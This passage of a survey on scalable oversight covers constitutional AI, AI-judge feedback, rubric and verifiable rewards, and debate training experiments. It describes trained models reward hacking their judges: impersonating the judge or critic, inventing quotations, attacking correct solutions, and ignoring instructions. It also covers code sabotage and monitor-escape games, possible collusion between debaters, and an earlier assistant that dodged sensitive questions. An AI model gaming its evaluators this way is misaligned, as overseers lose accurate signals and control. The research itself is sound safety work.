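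Ought, a nonprofit that studied factored cognition, first had people split up tasks, but in March 2019 it switched to having them split up the evaluation of answers. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons for the switch. Interesting tasks needed extremely large trees of subtasks. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, and if a capable model can already answer a question, there is little point in rebuilding its answer from small pieces. A model that cannot copy a demonstration exactly also needs to know which imperfect attempts are better, and an evaluation supplies that information as a reward. For these practical reasons, Ought moved from the imitation version of amplification toward the version closest to RLHF.

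In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a music critic thought of an album but could read only 650 characters, too few for the whole review. Two experts had read all of it, and one was trying to mislead the judge, though any quotations had to be genuine. The judge could ask up to six questions. For each question, the experts again gave competing answers, and a different judge chose between them in the same way.

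This did not yet work reliably, and the trees still grew too large. One ran for more than two months, with 22 people completing 195 assignments, and never reached an answer. To fix this, Ought had the two experts agree on a single branch to explore and concede the rest. Debate works in essentially the same way, so the methods turned out to be related in practice as well as in theory.

Ought then tried a simpler task, described in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation* (2020). Participants judged short arguments about movie reviews, but each saw only one step of an argument and not the review itself. They caught some false claims by spotting an implausible step. But they often disagreed about whether a step was valid, which made the method unreliable even for arguments of one to five steps. Ought expected better results from clearer instructions, more varied evidence and larger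 trees.

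## How much human judgement remains when AI systems do the scoring

Debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling all nominally take their training signal from a person. But Leike and colleagues expected that person to do a "smaller and smaller part" of the evaluation over successive rounds of recursive reward modeling. Users would give coarser feedback and leave the details to automated systems they had come to trust. Each remaining human judgement would become "increasingly leveraged", meaning that it would affect more of the training.

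The table lists four arrangements, starting with the one closest to a human label.

| Who scores | What people decide | How often | How a human mistake reaches the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person with an AI critic | Which answer is better, after reading the critique | For every comparison | As one wrong verdict |
| A reward model trained on assisted labels | The same, but only for a sample of answers | Thousands of times, before or during training | The reward model repeats it on similar answers |
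| An AI judge with written principles | The principles and a few worked examples | Once, with later revisions | Through every label that relies on the faulty principle |
| An AI judge with a general prompt | The prompt and the choice of judge | Once | Through every label |

Developers usually combine the first two arrangements. A person can overrule an AI critic that reports a nonexistent flaw, but will often miss what the critic misses. A reward model trained on that person's labels then scores new answers with nobody there to overrule it. In the last two rounds of DeepSeek's proof-writing project, automatic labels replaced the experts' labels, which took the project beyond the second arrangement.

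### Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained an assistant to avoid harm without asking people to label harmful answers. Instead, people wrote short principles, which the team called a constitution.

In the first of two training stages, a model trained only to be helpful answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. When asked how to break into a neighbor's wifi, for example, it recommended an app. The team then had the model criticize its answer using a randomly chosen principle and rewrite it. After four rounds, they trained a fresh model on the rewritten answers and ordinary helpful ones.

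The second stage was RLHF with a different labeler. The new model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a separate feedback model received them as options A and B of a multiple-choice question. One version of the question asked which answer a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The feedback model's probabilities for A and B became the label. These labels and human comparisons for helpfulness trained one reward model, and reinforcement learning proceeded as usual.

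| Material | From people | From models |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons for helpfulness | 135,296 | None |
| Comparisons for harmlessness | None | 182,831 |
| Prompts designed to provoke harm | 42,496 | 140,335 |
| Principles | 16 for rewriting, 16 for comparing | None |

AI systems made about 57% of the comparisons. The experiment removed human labels from only one half of the objective. Human judgement also entered indirectly, because the model that wrote and criticized the first answers had already been trained with RLHF to be helpful.

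Each of the 16 principles for comparing answers shaped about 11,400 labels on average, so a badly worded one could distort many of them, but it was also easy to replace. Anthropic's previous assistant had often dodged sensitive questions because crowdworkers had instructions to choose the more harmless answer, and refusing to answer is harmless. Correcting that in RLHF would have required new human comparisons. With a constitution, the team could change a sentence and have the model relabel everything. They rewrote some principles after overtrained models became too harsh or padded their answers with phrases like "you are valid, valued, and cared for", and the changes seemed to help.

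People also made technical choices that affected every label. When the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%, so the team limited them to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 99% label pushes the scores of two answers about 4.6 points apart, while a 60% label pushes them only 0.4 apart. Without the limit, the trained assistant gave more extreme answers.

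Crowdworkers rated the finished assistant as more harmless than one trained by RLHF on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. But the comparison was uneven, because the workers were now told to prefer answers that engaged with a question over evasive ones, while the RLHF assistant had learned from comparisons made under the old instructions. Bai and colleagues think this probably lowered the RLHF assistant's score, so part of the improvement may have come from better human instructions rather than from AI labels. People also still did the final evaluation, which took more than 18,000 new comparisons.

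### A judge with a general prompt

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) directly compared AI feedback with human feedback, which the Anthropic work had not done. A Google language model, PaLM 2 Large, read pairs of answers and judged which was better. Some prompts contained little more than that question, while others resembled the detailed instructions given to human labelers. The researchers ran each pair twice, reversing the order, because models tend to favor an answer for its position.

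The judge had been trained to follow instructions, but not with reinforcement learning. Any human judgement in its labels therefore came from its training data and the prompt, not from a reward model fitted to people's preferences.

The researchers also tried a version called direct RLAIF, which has no reward model. The judge marks each answer from 1 to 10, and the reward is the average mark weighted by the judge's probabilities. If it gives a 50% chance each to 7 and 8, the mark is 7.5. Human evaluators compared the results with a baseline that had received only supervised training:

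| Training | Summaries preferred to baseline | Helpful answers preferred to baseline | Answers rated harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | – | 64% |
| RLHF | 73% | 64% | 76% |
| RLAIF with a reward model | 71% | 63% | 88% |
| Direct RLAIF, smaller judge | 74% | 66% | Not tested |

Lee and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between RLHF and RLAIF on summaries and helpfulness, and AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. The AI judge agreed with human labels on summaries 78% of the time, compared with an estimated 73–77% agreement between people. That comparison favors the AI judge because it was tested only on pairs where the human labelers had been confident.

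A much smaller AI judge agreed with people only 63% of the time, yet evaluators preferred summaries from a policy trained on its labels over the baseline's in 68% of comparisons. So an AI judge can be useful even if it disagrees with people fairly often. But people can judge short summaries and everyday conversations fairly well, so the study provides little evidence about the harder tasks for which researchers proposed debate and recursive reward modeling.

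Some of RLAIF's apparent success comes from using a judge that is stronger than the model that wrote the training answers. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, noticed that developers often trained a model on answers from GPT-3.5 and then used GPT-4 to compare its outputs. Training on GPT-4's answers, without the feedback step, worked as well or better for every base model they tried. In such cases, the feedback mostly passes on the stronger model's abilities. This cannot explain Lee and colleagues' result for helpful answers under direct RLAIF, where the judge and the starting policy were the same model.

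Sharma and colleagues warn against applying their finding to RLHF. People find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one, but a language model may need more computation for the comparison because it has to read both answers.

Human and AI feedback also contain different kinds of error. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) repeats a common description of human feedback as "high-noise, low-bias" and AI feedback as low-noise and high-bias. Careless mistakes by many labelers partly cancel out when developers fit a reward model to their labels. A single AI judge that overrates confident prose will do so in every batch, so collecting more of its labels will not help. But "low-bias" understates the bias in human feedback, since people approved of copied summaries and tend to favor answers that match their beliefs. Combining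 the two sources might catch more errors, though Lee and colleagues tried this and found no improvement over human feedback alone.

### Rubrics and self-reward

With a general prompt, the judge has to work out what makes an answer good. A rubric specifies this for each task as a list of criteria. In the version described by Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, the reward for answer y to prompt x is

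r(x, y) = Σ wⱼ cⱼ(x, y) / Σ wⱼ

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it does not, and wⱼ is that criterion's weight. Essential criteria count 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and avoiding a common pitfall 0.9. Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain has one criterion of each kind. An answer that meets all except the important one scores 2.2 / 2.9, or 0.76. Gunjal and colleagues also let the judge read the whole rubric and give one overall mark, which worked better in their tests.

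People did not have to write the rubrics. A language model produced 7 to 20 criteria per prompt from a reference answer, which came from an expert or a stronger model. To see how much the human contribution mattered, Gunjal and colleagues trained models on medical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by physicians:

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
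| AI judge's mark from 1 to 10, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Model-written rubrics, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, based on reference answers | 35.9% |

Gunjal and colleagues emphasize the value of expert guidance, and reference answers added almost four points. But two thirds of the improvement over the simple mark came from rubrics that a model wrote without a reference answer. Human judgement still defined success in this experiment, because the benchmark scored the results against the physicians' criteria.

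A small experiment in *Autorubric* (2026) quantifies the leverage Leike and colleagues expected. Experts had curated an average of about 7.4 criteria for each of 402 prompts, and training used four fifths of the prompts. The policy wrote eight answers to each training prompt in each of five passes, so the AI judge applied every criterion 40 times. From roughly 2,400 criteria, the judge produced about 95,000 verdicts at a cost of about $12.

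The choice of judge also affects all of those verdicts. *Judging the Judges* (2026) notes that research on rubric rewards has concentrated on writing better rubrics and usually treats the judge as a fixed detail. A developer who picks a judge without testing alternatives may be making one of the most influential human decisions in the process.

Some recent systems write their own scoring criteria. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the policy researches a task and writes the rubric for its own training. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) reports that a model with 4 billion parameters succeeded on 72.3% of its test tasks when it wrote and scored its own rubrics. Training the rubric writer against verified outcomes raised this to 74.8%, compared with 73.1% when a much larger outside model wrote and scored the rubrics. The system needed an independent check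 of whether the rubrics led to success, but no human verdicts or stronger judge.

In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter model invent integration problems, solve them and learn from the verdicts of a fixed copy of itself. Trained without answer keys, the model scored 43% on a qualifying exam for MIT's integration contest, slightly above GPT-4o's 42%. On a number puzzle, the team tried four prompts for the judge. The model being trained learned to exploit three of them, and only the most explicit prompt kept the verdicts accurate. People judged no answers during training, but the accuracy of the verdicts depended on how they worded the judge's prompt.

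Companies combine these sources. The Chinese company Moonshot released the model K2 in 2025. *Kimi K2*, a summary of the model's technical report, describes a critic that first learned from preference data and then ranked K2's answers in pairs, using several sets of rubrics, including human-annotated ones. *Born To Be Agentic* reports that the rewards for mathematics and code came from existing solutions or unit tests, which are short programs that check whether code behaves as intended.

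In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of separate principles with a longer constitution that explains the reasons behind them. Claude uses it to produce training data for future versions, including rankings of possible answers. People wrote the constitution, but they asked earlier Claude models and outside experts for comments. In other research, Anthropic has trained models on AI-written stories and documents about Claude, which can teach a model values through text, without any reward.

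### Whether an answer checker is the larger break

RLVR replaces the judge with an automatic check, such as an answer key or unit tests. In a widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization, the policy writes several solutions to each problem, and each solution's reward r counts relative to the rest of its group:

advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of eight solutions are correct, the correct ones get an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58, so training makes the correct solutions more likely. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, the rewards don't favor any of them. The same algorithm works with rubric scores or an AI judge's marks, so the source of the reward distinguishes RLVR.

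RLVR arguably departs further from human feedback than debate or amplification does. As originally proposed, debate depends on what a person finds convincing, and amplification depends on how a person combines answers. RLVR can score an answer with a program that checks whether it equals 5, so flattery and persuasion don't affect the score. The program will also reward a correct solution that no person would have thought of or preferred.

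*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) places much of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) at the lowest of five levels, where people are most involved. It separates where a standard comes from and how a score is calculated. A program may do the marking, but people still have to supply an answer or test for each new problem if each needs its own. Constitutional principles and rubric-based judges are one level higher because people can reuse the same standard on many answers. Ordinary RLHF occupies both levels, since people label individual comparisons and the reward model then reuses their judgement.

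The ladder measures how much work people must keep doing, not how far their opinions determine what counts as correct. If everyone came to prefer blunt answers to polite ones, the right preference labels would change, but the answer to an arithmetic problem would not. An answer key can be wrong about mathematics, whereas a preference label can be wrong only about what people want or would want if they were better informed. An answer key can therefore require a lot of human work and still depend less on human judgement than a constitution that is written once.

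People choose the problems and write the checks in RLVR, which supports the case for its continuity with RLHF. But people also choose the questions for debate and amplification, so choosing the problems does not make RLVR any closer to RLHF than those methods are. Writing the checks matters more. Wen and colleagues chose to reward programs for passing only the two easiest tests, which let faulty code earn full marks. The automatic checker used by Simonds and colleagues instead rejected correct integrals written in the wrong format, and people had to assess the final results by hand.

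How far RLVR departs from human judgement depends on how answers are checked. Once people have agreed on the statement to prove, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof leaves little room for human judgement. Unit tests reflect someone's view of what the software should do. A reference answer to a medical question may be one expert's judgement, even if a program compares the model's answer with it. Gunjal and colleagues describe RLVR as a rubric with a single criterion. This is mathematically correct, but it doesn't specify whether a program or another model decides if the criterion is met.

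Debate experiments can also contain less human judgement than the original proposal. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained Google DeepMind models to debate solutions to mathematics problems before a weaker AI judge. The reward included no human verdicts. People wrote the prompts and limited the length of critiques. The answer key was used only to measure the results and to train a comparison model by RLVR. The best accuracy on new problems was 77.3% for RLVR, which used more information about each problem, compared with 74.7% for debate and 72.6% for an AI judge without a debate.

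As in the original amplification experiments, the researchers replaced the human on tasks where they could check the results. Kenton and colleagues say that anyone with reliable answers would train on them instead of using debate. Debate is meant for tasks without such answers, including open-ended research, summaries of very long documents and decisions involving conflicting values.

RLVR is also closer to RLHF's history than its name suggests. In the 2017 experiments, the Atari agents used for comparison learned from the game's score, an automatic reward. RLVR applies this older kind of reward to language models but doesn't solve RLHF's original problem, which was how to train for goals that have no score.

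## Does a strengthened evaluator hold up under training?

Most experiments on debate measure whether it helps a judge reach better verdicts on answers that a model has already written. RLHF's central weakness appears during training, when a model learns to win approval by exploiting the evaluator's mistakes. A method that improves verdicts on fixed answers could still fail when a model trains against it. The most informative training experiments date from 2026, and all of them used an AI judge.

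### Verdicts that nobody trained on

The earliest tests with human judges found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to argue for a right or wrong answer to questions about stories of around 5,000 words. Judges had 90 seconds with each story, too little time to read it. They were more accurate when they saw quotations the writers had picked out, but the arguments did not improve their accuracy further.

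The writers had argued without seeing the opposing case, so nobody had rebutted the misleading arguments. Parrish and colleagues added rebuttals in a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), and gave judges up to five minutes per decision. Judges chose correctly 74.8% of the time with quotations alone and 72.2% when they also read both rounds of argument, a difference that was not statistically significant.

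Later experiments hid the story from the judge completely. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael describes debaters who have read the story and can show the judge verified quotations from it. He compares debate with "consultancy", his stand-in for RLHF, in which a single expert argues for an answer that has an even chance of being wrong. In a 2023 study by Michael and colleagues, judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people and 74% after consultancies. Debates between copies of GPT-4 did not help.

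Khan and colleagues (2024) had more success with AI debaters, generating several arguments at each turn and keeping the most persuasive. Human and AI judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, which suggested that persuasive skill helps the honest side more. But the judges still could not see the story. The gains over consultancy were smaller when Kenton and colleagues (2024) tried mathematics, coding and logic problems that the judge could read in full.

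Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, suggest that some of the earlier benefit came from debaters finding the relevant passage for the judge. That help would not have been enough for code evaluators, who often miss bugs even with everything in front of them.

### When a critic improves the verdict

Elasky and colleagues therefore gave the judge the whole problem. A strong model proposed a solution, a second copy of it agreed or disagreed and gave reasons, and a weaker model decided whether the solution was correct. They used programming problems and the visual puzzles of the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, then added mathematics in a later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*

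The judge's score was its macro-F1, which gives equal weight to its performance on correct and incorrect solutions. If 60.8% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves every solution is right 60.8% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 0.38.

| Task | Debater and judge | Solution alone | Solution defended by its author | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
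| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
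| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |

Elasky and colleagues count five successes out of eight when they compare debate with a baseline in which the model that wrote the solution also defends it. Showing the judge only the solution is closer to ordinary RLAIF, and against that baseline the gpt-oss gain in mathematics disappears, because debate had only undone the harm that the model's self-defense did to the judge. The four remaining gains are clear, and all of them came with the more capable pairs of models.

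In their original experiments, Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped if the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic wrote. The gpt-oss judge did not meet the second condition on programming problems. In a sample of its correct verdicts, it did its own checking in 67 to 82% of cases without a critic but in only 16 to 31% with one, when it mostly summarized the critic's opinion. The analysis covered only five pairs of models, so these conditions are a plausible explanation rather than an established rule.

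Even the successful judges may have been deferring to the critic. In one comparison, the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics probably make more mistakes on harder problems, which would explain part of the drop. Elasky and colleagues still think much of the judge's behavior was "likely just rubber stamping".

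The critic's first statement produced nearly all of the gain and further rounds added almost nothing, so these debates worked much like the assisted evaluation in recursive reward modeling. Michael objected in a comment that this was not adversarial debate, since the critic was free to agree with the solution. A deferential judge does well with a critic that is trying to be accurate, but debate training rewards the critic for winning, which gives it a reason to exploit that deference.

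### Google DeepMind's training experiment

Early attempts to train debaters also used stories hidden from the judge. Anthropic (2023) found no significant improvement in the judge's accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), by Arnesen, Rein and Michael, reported the first such improvement. Both projects assigned each debater an answer, which was wrong half the time, so they could measure whether training made debates more informative, but not whether it led a model to choose better answers, as RLHF is meant to do.

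In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of whether a strengthened evaluator holds up under training. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to play both Alice, who solves a mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticizes her solution. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout training and could solve 66.7% of the test problems on its own. The model being trained began slightly below that level and soon passed it.

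The judge read each exchange and voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six of the eight votes went to Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. The comparison run had no Bob, so it was ordinary RLAIF with the same judge. A third setup, RLVR, replaced the judge with an answer key to give an approximate ceiling on what a judge could achieve.

| Training | Number of runs | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
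|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 3 | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while the reward kept rising |
| Debate | 4 | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
| Answer key | 1 | 77.3% | Accuracy leveled off |

Kenton and colleagues summarize the gain as the share of the gap between the AI judge and the answer key that debate closed:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

This percentage is less certain than it looks, because the ceiling comes from a single run. Debate would have closed 37% of the gap if that run had peaked one point higher, and 57% if it had peaked one point lower. The team calculated a 99.87% probability that debate's peak was really higher than the AI judge's, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

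### Why stability matters more than two points

The researchers needed the answer key to find each run's peak accuracy. A developer without one would see only the reward, which kept rising after accuracy had started to fall. They would probably stop too late and end up with a model whose accuracy was well below 72.6%. With debate, stopping late reduced accuracy only slightly.

Debate kept accuracy up because the judge went on telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers tracked this with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. With TP and FP for the correct and incorrect answers the judge accepts, and TN and FN for the incorrect and correct answers it rejects,

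MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

An invented example shows why they preferred this to the judge's accuracy. Suppose Alice gives 100 answers, 75 of them correct, and then learns to sound more convincing without solving any more problems:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 70 of 75 | 74 of 75 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 10 of 25 | 22 of 25 |
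| Alice's approval rate | 80% | 96% |
| Judge's accuracy | 85% | 77% |
| MCC | 0.58 | 0.24 |

The judge's accuracy falls by only eight points because most of the answers are correct anyway. MCC falls by more than half, which better reflects how weakly the judge's approval now correlates with correctness.

Without Bob, the judge's MCC declined steadily. Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the absent critic, to write in an authoritative tone and to declare problems flawed. The impersonation appeared in about 90% of her solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern with learned reward models, but they used a "gold" model as the standard, whereas this experiment used true correctness.

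With Bob, MCC stayed stable much longer, and Alice did not develop most of these tricks. She still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. Bob found real gaps in her reasoning but also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers.

Slower learning may explain part of debate's stability. The team cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles in balance, and only half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems, so she had less opportunity to learn tricks in the same number of steps. But her accuracy leveled off about 40% of the way through training and then held. Matches between earlier and later versions of the players also suggested that neither was still improving much by then. If debate had only delayed the failure, accuracy would more likely have kept climbing toward a later peak.

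Two simpler remedies failed. The first was to show the judge two solutions and ask for the better one, which is how RLHF usually collects judgements. The policy learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. The second was to ask Alice to write in short numbered steps, but her accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster.

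An additional round of debate helped when the judge was weaker. When the team turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its response to 50 words, Alice exploited it sooner. Bob's critique slowed the exploitation, and Alice's rebuttal slowed it further. With both, Alice reached nearly the same accuracy under the weakened judge as she had under the normal judge with a critique alone. Rebuttals had added nothing under the normal judge, as in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues.

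### Critics that learn to fool the judge

In early runs with no length limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge was biased toward longer text. Kenton and colleagues report in a blog post that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. To prevent this, they limited Bob to 50, 100 or 150 words and subtracted points when he went over.

The limit restored the balance but did not make Bob honest. He used bold type and capital letters, and demanded that the judge reject supposedly catastrophic errors. Against the weakened judge, he invented quotations from Alice's solution. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but he learned from the reward to attack them anyway. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably produce players that fool the judge unless developers restrict them.

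Kenton and colleagues accept some dishonesty from Bob because developers discard him after training and keep only Alice's first answer. They compare him to a defense attorney who makes the strongest case regardless of the truth. The arrangement works as long as false accusations succeed less often than true ones. But the 150-word limit that stops Bob from overwhelming the judge can also stop him from explaining a real but subtle error.

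Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time and stressed the opposite result. Their critics learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. When a critic made two statements, it sometimes called the solution correct in the first and attacked it in the second. The judge rejected correct solutions more and more often.

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
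|---|---|---|
| Model being trained | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B or the untrained debater |
| Problems | Competition problems that left much to learn | An easier set, largely solved already |
| Private reasoning | No tight limit | At most 768 tokens |
| Critiques | Limited to 50–150 words | No comparable limit |
| Judge's reliability | Held up much longer than without a critic | Fell, sharply with the weaker judge |
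| Accuracy of solutions | Higher peak than without a critic | Rose throughout, and beat training without a critic under the weaker judge |

Kenton and colleagues attribute the different results partly to the choice of problems. The Qwen model could already solve most of them, so Wells and colleagues probably had to restrict its reasoning to leave room for improvement. But both experiments rewarded the critic for every rejection and usually gave it the last word. Bob also dominated when he had no word limit. The two projects therefore seem to have found the same weakness, which one of them limited by capping the number of words.

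In the experiment by Wells and colleagues, the solutions improved even as the judge became less reliable. This is possible because training compares several solutions to the same problem. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. Although it rejects most correct solutions, they still get a higher reward on average than the group as a whole, so training favors them. But if the critic wins nearly every time, all solutions get about the same reward and the training signal disappears. This may be why accuracy collapsed in the DeepMind runs without a word limit.

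A fairer reward might not be enough to produce honest critics. Kenton and colleagues froze Alice and trained Bob with the answer key. He learned to classify her answers reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from or that the judge was resistant to changing its verdict.

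Better theory does not automatically solve the problem either. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models in prover-estimator debate, the protocol designed to prevent obfuscated arguments. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions but still reported misaligned incentives.

### Whether the critic has to learn too

In theory, debate has an advantage over a fixed critic because the opponent improves along with the model. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment tested how much this matters without training any model. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model scored every pair. In some tests, they also collected 20 replies to each critique, which took more than 50,000 model calls and cost about $500 per problem.

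With all the scores available, the researchers could imitate training by selecting from the samples. They modeled a stronger proposer as one that picks the best-scoring of ten solutions, and a stronger critic as one that picks the most damaging of ten critiques. They could then strengthen each side separately and see which change made the chosen solutions more accurate.

On programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone raised approval but lowered accuracy, much as in Gao and colleagues' best-of-n experiments. Adding an ordinary critique reversed the fall in accuracy, and choosing the most damaging critique gave no significant further improvement. On logic puzzles, choosing by the judge's score alone raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Strengthening the critic made no significant difference on puzzles or in formal mathematics. Replies to the critic helped with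 puzzles and programs but hurt in mathematics. Arcadia Alignment also let proposers write extra text for private reasoning, to check whether the gains came only from more computation. Debate still did better on programs and puzzles, but not in mathematics.

The DeepMind results suggest the opposite. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues used fixed models as critics and did no better than with the judge alone, so they concluded that Bob had to train together with Alice. If they are right, assisted evaluation with a fixed critic would also fail under long training.

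The most likely explanation is that the two methods apply different kinds of pressure. Picking the best of ten solutions to one problem can find an answer that happens to fool the judge. Reinforcement learning can find a trick that works on every problem, such as impersonating the judge, and train the policy to use it each time. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, the ability to win over the judge carried over to new problems better than mathematical skill did, which suggests that such tricks transfer easily. A fixed critic that catches most ordinary errors may miss a trick that the policy developed specifically to fool it.

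Arcadia Alignment lists this lack of transfer between problems as a limitation. Its main results also rest on 28 problems, and the estimates became less precise as the critic became stronger, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed.

### A wider gap between judge and model

Debate is meant for AI systems that are far more capable than their judges. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how oversight changes as this capability gap grows. They set language models against each other in four games, with one side trying to subvert the other's oversight. One game was debate, with the judge as the overseer. The others were the party game Mafia, the detection of hidden flaws in code, and a role-play in which an AI system tries to escape its monitor.

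They rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess. If the overseer's rating is E_G and its opponent's is E_H, the overseer's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

RLHF uses the same kind of formula to predict preferences, with a different base. A player rated 400 points below another has about a 9% chance of winning. Each model also had a general rating, based on how often people preferred its answers to those of other chatbots. The researchers fitted lines showing how skill in each game rose with general ability.

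Results differed across the four games. More capable models judged debates better, while the debaters' rating stayed level, as expected when two equally skilled players oppose each other. In the coding game, attackers improved faster with capability than overseers did. Stronger attackers did better because they more often wrote flawed code that still passed the ordinary tests, not because they hid the flaws better.

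Engels and colleagues then calculated what would happen if a trusted model supervised a slightly stronger one, which supervised the next, and so on, as in recursive reward modeling. Every link has to hold, so a longer chain has more places to fail, but each link has a smaller gap to bridge. With the best number of links for each game, the estimates for a total gap of 400 points were:

| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
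|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Hidden flaws in code | 10.0% |
| Escape role-play | 9.4% |

Debate's much higher success rate is misleading, because a judge who flipped a coin would be right 50% of the time, while a player acting at random would almost never win the other games. At this gap, the debate judge's verdicts are close to chance, and Engels and colleagues expect success rates to fall further as the gap widens.

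These estimates may be too pessimistic or too optimistic for trained debaters. The researchers prompted the models to play each role rather than training them, and they never ran a whole chain. Instead, they calculated the results for a chain from single games, assuming that the links were independent. Debate can also help a judge that is much weaker than its debater. In one pair tested by Elasky and colleagues, the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve only 12.5% of the logic puzzles and the debater 62.5%, yet debate raised the judge's score from 0.72 to 0.91. A proposed solution to a puzzle can be much easier to check than to find, as Leike's argument for assisted evaluation requires.

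### Human judges and tasks without answers

None of the 2026 training runs used human verdicts as the reward. Kenton and colleagues doubt this will be practical, since a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens. They expect people to write the rules of debate and audit the results, while AI systems do the judging. We therefore don't yet know whether debate would protect a human judge during training. A person would probably notice a solution that impersonates the judge, but might be more easily swayed than an AI judge by flattery or by an argument that fits their beliefs.

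All the training runs that measured better answers used mathematics. Kenton and colleagues warn that sound reasoning may be harder to tell from persuasive reasoning when a task involves value judgements. But the setup may have made debate look worse in one respect than it would elsewhere. The judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was right, and a faulty argument can still lead to a correct answer, so even after Bob exposed an error, the judge might have had to solve the problem to reach a verdict. For many other tasks, finding the flaw would be enough.

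Kenton and colleagues suggest testing debate on tasks without known answers by having a weaker AI system judge the debates and a more powerful one assess the results. This would resemble Gao and colleagues' use of a "gold" reward model and have the same weakness. If both systems made the same mistake, the experiment would count it as a success.

The Google DeepMind judge was also close to the model it supervised. Both came from the same family, and Alice's best accuracy under debate was only about eight points above the judge's accuracy alone. The team instructed Alice to give wrong answers, but she soon learned in training to ignore the instruction, because solving the problems was an easier way to win. A model that had acquired a hidden goal would be a harder test. If both players shared that goal, they could agree to mislead the judge, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that debate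 gives a reliable signal only when both sides are trying to win.

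## Latent knowledge: asking what the model knows that the evaluator cannot see

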